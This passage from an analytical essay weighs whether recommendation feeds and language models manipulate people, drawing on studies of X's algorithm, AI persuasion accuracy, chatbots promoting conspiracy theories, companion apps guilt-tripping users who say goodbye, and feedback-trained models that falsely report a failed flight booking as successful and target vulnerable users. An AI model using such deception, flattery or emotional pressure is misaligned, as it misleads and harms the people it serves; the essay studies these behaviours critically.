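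People who saw less hostility also felt less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey. In the preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement. They also found that hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts in general attracted more than other posts. These findings count against the simplest version of the worry, that any system that optimises for engagement must make people hate each other.

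The researchers chose the order of the posts, so their experiment shows what a feed can do but not what X's own feed does. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own algorithm in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of the accounts they followed.

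Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed increased their use of X by 0.14 standard deviations on a combined measure of engagement. It also made their views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2 percent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching did not change their party loyalties or their feelings about the other party.

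Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts keep appearing in a chronological feed. This could also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020, which replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, found no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out another explanation, that people who had already chosen a chronological feed react differently from everyone else.

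The rise in engagement shows only that people used X more. The changes in opinion are more relevant to Shaw's critique, but some participants may have changed their minds because a post gave them a good argument. Neither experiment on X recorded whether people were weighing reasons, so the results don't show whether the influence was of the kind Shaw condemns.

The accounts people follow are the closest evidence here of a lasting preference, but people may keep following an account only because they never get round to removing it. A summary from the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which may need much longer than a few weeks to change. The deeper values that concerned Shaw could also take that long to change, and no experiment described here ran long enough to find out.

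One result is evidence against the idea that apps change what people want. Brown cites an experiment in which Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Though nobody paid them to, 78 percent set limits that constrained them, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. These people were using their phones more than they wanted to, which is a real harm, but they would not have wanted the limits if the apps had remade their desires.

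Brown's explanation is that recommenders rely on behaviour, which is poor evidence of what people want on reflection. A system can record that someone stopped at a video for twelve seconds, but the pause doesn't show whether she enjoyed the video, hated it or was distracted. On the present evidence, feeds are better at exploiting impulses that people would rather not have than at giving them new values.

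### Can a feed manipulate without intending to?

Even if the app in the invented example did change the woman's tastes, it is unclear who, if anyone, manipulated her. Most philosophical definitions of manipulation, including the hidden-influence account, require an intention. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) considers whether the company, its engineers or the software could have had one. A company may intend to maximise revenue, but that isn't an intention to influence anyone in a particular way. Its engineers may not have foreseen the result, and whether software can have intentions at all is highly controversial. On most definitions, a feed could therefore do its users a good deal of harm without anyone having manipulated them.

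*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University post by philosophers who think that manipulation does not require intention, gives a hypothetical example. An engineer builds an algorithm to suggest interesting videos on Instagram. It ends up showing extremist propaganda beside gun advertisements, because both sympathisers and horrified opponents keep watching. The engineer did not intend this, yet something seems to have manipulated the viewers.

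A definition of manipulation that simply dropped intention would cover too many cases. The post describes Daniel, who is three months sober when he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has influenced him without engaging his reason, but has not manipulated him. The philosophers therefore add that behaviour is manipulative only if its tendency to influence people in this way helps explain why it occurs. The stranger would look the same whatever Daniel felt, whereas the algorithm shows propaganda because of its effect on viewers.

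This works well for the feud clips. In the first week, the woman watches 20 minutes less a day because the app shows her the clips, and the only explanation for showing them is that they change what she will watch later. It is less clear that the app has bypassed her reason. A music teacher who makes a pupil sit through operas until she likes them also shapes a taste by exposure, and most people would call that education.

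Graff objects, on more practical grounds, that nobody can explain many of the outputs of a complex neural network. He proposes judging online influence by its risks instead. It is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. Nobody has to prove what the company intended or that a particular user suffered. Similarly, exposing people to asbestos wrongs them before anyone falls ill.

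Graff thinks that people are autonomous when they can respond to good reasons and their decisions fit their wider commitments. His example is Alice, who sees photographs of her friends at parties, feels dissatisfied with her quiet evenings and buys concert tickets from the next advertisement. The algorithm put the photographs before the advertisement because people like her are then more likely to click on it. One such purchase doesn't undermine her autonomy, but if she had decided to spend her evenings learning French, a long run of them would mean that she was no longer directing that part of her life.

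The comparison with asbestos assumes a lot, because doctors know that asbestos causes cancer, but nobody has comparable evidence that feeds harm autonomy. Graff says that his examples are mostly illustrations. Still, his approach suits Shaw's argument better than the word "manipulation" does, because her test concerns how a change in someone comes about, whether or not anybody meant to cause it.

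### Power over whole populations

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar doubt that the main wrong of "automated influence" is done to individuals. They use the term for using AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them to change their behaviour. They accept that this sometimes manipulates people, and they don't think manipulation has to be hidden. But they point out that a targeted advertisement will probably fail to sway any given person, and that when it succeeds the stakes are usually low.

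Benn and Lazar worry more about the effect on groups, which they call stochastic manipulation. As with nudges, a slight effect on each person can add up across a population. A few companies hold this power, and outsiders can't find out how well it works. Benn and Lazar add that stochastic manipulation can damage democracy even when it fails, because people who suspect their fellow citizens are under someone else's control stop deliberating with them in good faith.

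Shaw had the same worry about unaccountable power when she complained that a handful of billionaires controlled the public's information, and she connected it to a wrong done to each person's capacity to reason. Benn and Lazar's case doesn't depend on that wrong, and it fits the evidence better. The effects on X were modest for each user, but one company decides how to rank the posts, and as Gauthier and colleagues point out, the results depend on its owner's preferences.

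Benn and Lazar see no easy remedy, because someone would have to decide what a better feed should promote. They think that letting the companies decide would add to the companies' power, and that letting governments decide would be worse. Shaw's call for stronger protection of personal data avoids this problem, since it restricts companies without giving anyone else control of the feed. But it might do little about a system that learns from what people watch inside the app, and the switch from cooking to feuds required no other information.

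## Do language models persuade with reasons or around them?

The experiments on feeds didn't establish whether people who changed their minds were weighing reasons. This is easier to study with language models, because they persuade in sentences, and researchers can count and check the claims in a conversation. The results don't fit neatly into Shaw's contrast between reasoned argument and unconscious influence, because language models seem to persuade best by arguing, but much of what they assert can be false. Shaw's essays don't discuss these experiments, so any application of her test to them is an inference.

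### More facts, fewer of them true

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.34 points compared with a control group. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points, the most of any strategy. Two techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening. Each additional checkable claim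 was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion.

Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it, and others were trained on data that also included details such as age, gender and party. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024; published in a journal in 2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, their odds of agreeing more with the other side afterwards were 81.7 percent higher than in debates between humans. Without the information, the odds were 21.3 percent higher, which could have been chance.

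Salvi and colleagues' main figures compare GPT-4 with human debaters, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without personal data. Salvi and colleagues' two figures together suggest that personal data raised the odds of agreeing more by about half, but they had only 150 debates in each condition, and the plausible range for the larger figure runs from 26 to 161 percent. A small average shift in opinion can also produce a big change in those odds. Hackenburg and colleagues' larger study is therefore better evidence on what personal data adds, and its results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to sell personalised political persuasion, as Cambridge Analytica did. But neither study tested a chatbot with access to weeks of someone's confidences, like the one that sold the burglar alarm.

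Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims, using a language model with web search. On a sample, its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. The check found that 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features would shift opinion by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven would be wrong.

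The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce more facts runs short of true ones and adds false ones.

### Out of conspiracy theories and into them

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in *Science* in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, although corrections of such beliefs usually have modest effects. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that the researchers had no human persuaders to compare with the model.

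It was also unclear why the conversations worked. People might have deferred to a machine they thought impartial, or warmed to a patient listener. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations with 2,193 Americans by changing one feature at a time. They told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to others as a debate. They also halved the length of the replies, told the AI to inform rather than persuade, and replaced the conversation with a single message that addressed the participant's own reasons. The effect weakened substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

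This is the best evidence that language models can persuade by giving reasons, and these conversations should pass Shaw's test. The model personalises its replies, but in a way she has no cause to dislike, since it answers the reasons a person has given, as a good teacher would. The result also supports her view of people as rational agents. Many scholars had assumed that evidence alone would not persuade people who believe in conspiracies.

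Unfortunately, the method also works in the other direction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for it or against it. The researchers' automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o:

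| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (0–100 scale) | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, with an instruction to argue accurately | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, debunking changed participants' minds no more on average than arguing for the conspiracy did, though it produced more of the very large changes. Participants who were given arguments for the conspiracy rated them as stronger than the other group rated the arguments against it.

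Telling the model to argue accurately removed most of its power to mislead, partly because it then failed to argue for the theory at all in about 15 percent of conversations. But even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in that experiment, belief in the conspiracy rose by about five points. A model can mislead people with true statements, as the house seller does in Sunstein's example.

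Participants still responded to evidence. In the first experiment, a second conversation corrected the false claims, and belief ended 5.8 points below where it had started. A fourth experiment used newer models. When the researchers told them to promote a conspiracy and allowed them to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy despite the same instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. A model's effect on belief can therefore depend more on how its developer built it than on how gullible its users are.

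### Guilt, flattery and fear

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, come closer to what Shaw described. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user and say goodbye 200 times to each of six apps. In five of them, 37.4 percent of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. Some appealed to guilt, some hinted at something the user would miss, and a few described the character physically holding the user back. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz, while the sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, never pressured the user to stay.

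The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. They stayed for 98 seconds when the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, and 42 when it pleaded that it needed them. The researchers linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, and found no role for guilt or enjoyment. In a sample of the conversations that continued, about three quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave.

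The pleading would fail Shaw's test, because it gives people no good reason to stay and seems to work by provoking them. The hint is a little harder to judge, because someone who stays to hear more may reasonably expect to learn something. Neither effect is large, and neither shows that the apps changed what anyone wanted. Still, companies have more to gain from the subtler hint, because in another experiment the pleading message made people much more inclined to give up the app than a neutral message did, while the hint made no difference.

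A chatbot could pick up such habits without anyone choosing them. Companies can train a model on user approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, which creates much the same incentive as training a feed on viewing time. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models this way on simulated users. When a flight booking failed, for instance, the model learned to say that it had succeeded, because users gave worse ratings when told about the error. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes, such as to take drugs, in users who rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

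These users were software, so the experiment shows what the incentive can produce, not how often it happens in practice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live experiment with human participants on a milder fault, sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Sycophantic replies made people surer that they were in the right, by about one point on the rating scale, and less willing to repair a conflict, by about half a point. People also rated these replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that trained its model on such ratings would be rewarding flattery.

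Sycophancy is a hard case for Shaw's test because a flattering model may give plenty of reasons. A man who has quarrelled with his sister might get four sensible arguments for his side and weigh each one. But he doesn't get his sister's side, and he is unlikely to notice because he enjoys being right. This fails Shaw's test only if weighing reasons includes having a fair chance to hear the ones against you.

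*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investments and health supplements. One version of the model had instructions to push a particular choice with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. A second version had the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. A third group of participants read cards that favoured one side.

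In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3 percent of the first version's replies and 8.8 percent of the second's, yet the results were nearly the same. Among people who were neutral or already leaned the model's way, 56 percent moved much further in that direction after talking to the first version and 55 percent after the second, compared with 47 percent of those who read the cards. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the labels from the software used to detect the tactics often differed from those of human raters in difficult cases.

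The results for health were different. Among people who had preferred the other supplement, the first version won over 55 percent, the second 41 percent and the cards 46 percent. So manipulative instructions sometimes help, but on policy they added little to the effect of one-sided argument.

### Can people weigh what they cannot check?

Arguments that come too fast for people to assess are a problem for Shaw's test. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations with 6,923 people. On ten British policy questions, the models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models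 to the debaters' speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had received coaching.

At full speed, the models made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds. Checking them all at two minutes each would take more than an hour. The participants could hardly tell which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

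A reader in this position can still judge whether a claim is relevant, whether it fits what she already knows and whether the conclusion follows, but she has to take the claim's truth on trust. People often do this, and it isn't irrational. A patient can't check most of what a doctor tells him, but he knows that the doctor has a licence and could lose it. The participants in this study didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, let alone who had instructed it to persuade them.

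Whether making many claims counts as giving reasons depends on why more claims are more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three explanations without choosing between them. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that matters to a particular listener. In both cases the listener is responding to reasons, and Shaw should object only if the claims are inaccurate. But people may also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. That rule of thumb is sensible when arguments take effort to find, but not when a machine can produce 37 claims for either side. Anyone who exploits it is using the kind of mental shortcut that worried Shaw.

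Defenders of AI persuasion can reasonably reply that a persuader who offers evidence treats people as rational agents, as Shaw asked. Facts persuaded better than moral reframing, and removing them removed much of the effect on conspiracy beliefs. If a voter changes her mind after learning from a chatbot that a railway will cost twice what she thought, it would be condescending to say the chatbot manipulated her because she read the figure quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues add some evidence from a follow-up survey five to ten months later. The models' effects faded no faster than those of human persuaders, whereas they should have faded faster if the models had simply rushed people past their own judgment. Both faded a great deal, with the models' effect falling from 12.9 points to 1.9.

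The reply is convincing about listeners but doesn't address whether the persuader is honest. A forger relies on a bank clerk who reads documents carefully, and the clerk's care doesn't make the forgery respectful. Likewise, the models that promoted conspiracies relied on people's willingness to follow evidence and gave them false evidence.

As with the shark sign, Shaw's test doesn't clearly condemn this. To cover such cases, the test must also require the persuader to have good grounds for believing the reasons it offers. Inaccurate argument would then count as manipulation when someone picks claims for their effect without caring whether they are true, but not when someone makes an honest mistake. Software may be unable to care whether its claims are true, but the person who instructs it to be as persuasive as possible can.

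With that condition added, the conversations that debunked conspiracies with accurate evidence still pass, and those that promoted conspiracies with invented evidence fail. It is still unclear whether the political conversations pass, even where every claim was true, because nobody has established how much of the persuasion came from the content of the claims and how much from their number. Researchers could find out more by giving some participants a search engine and unlimited time between messages.
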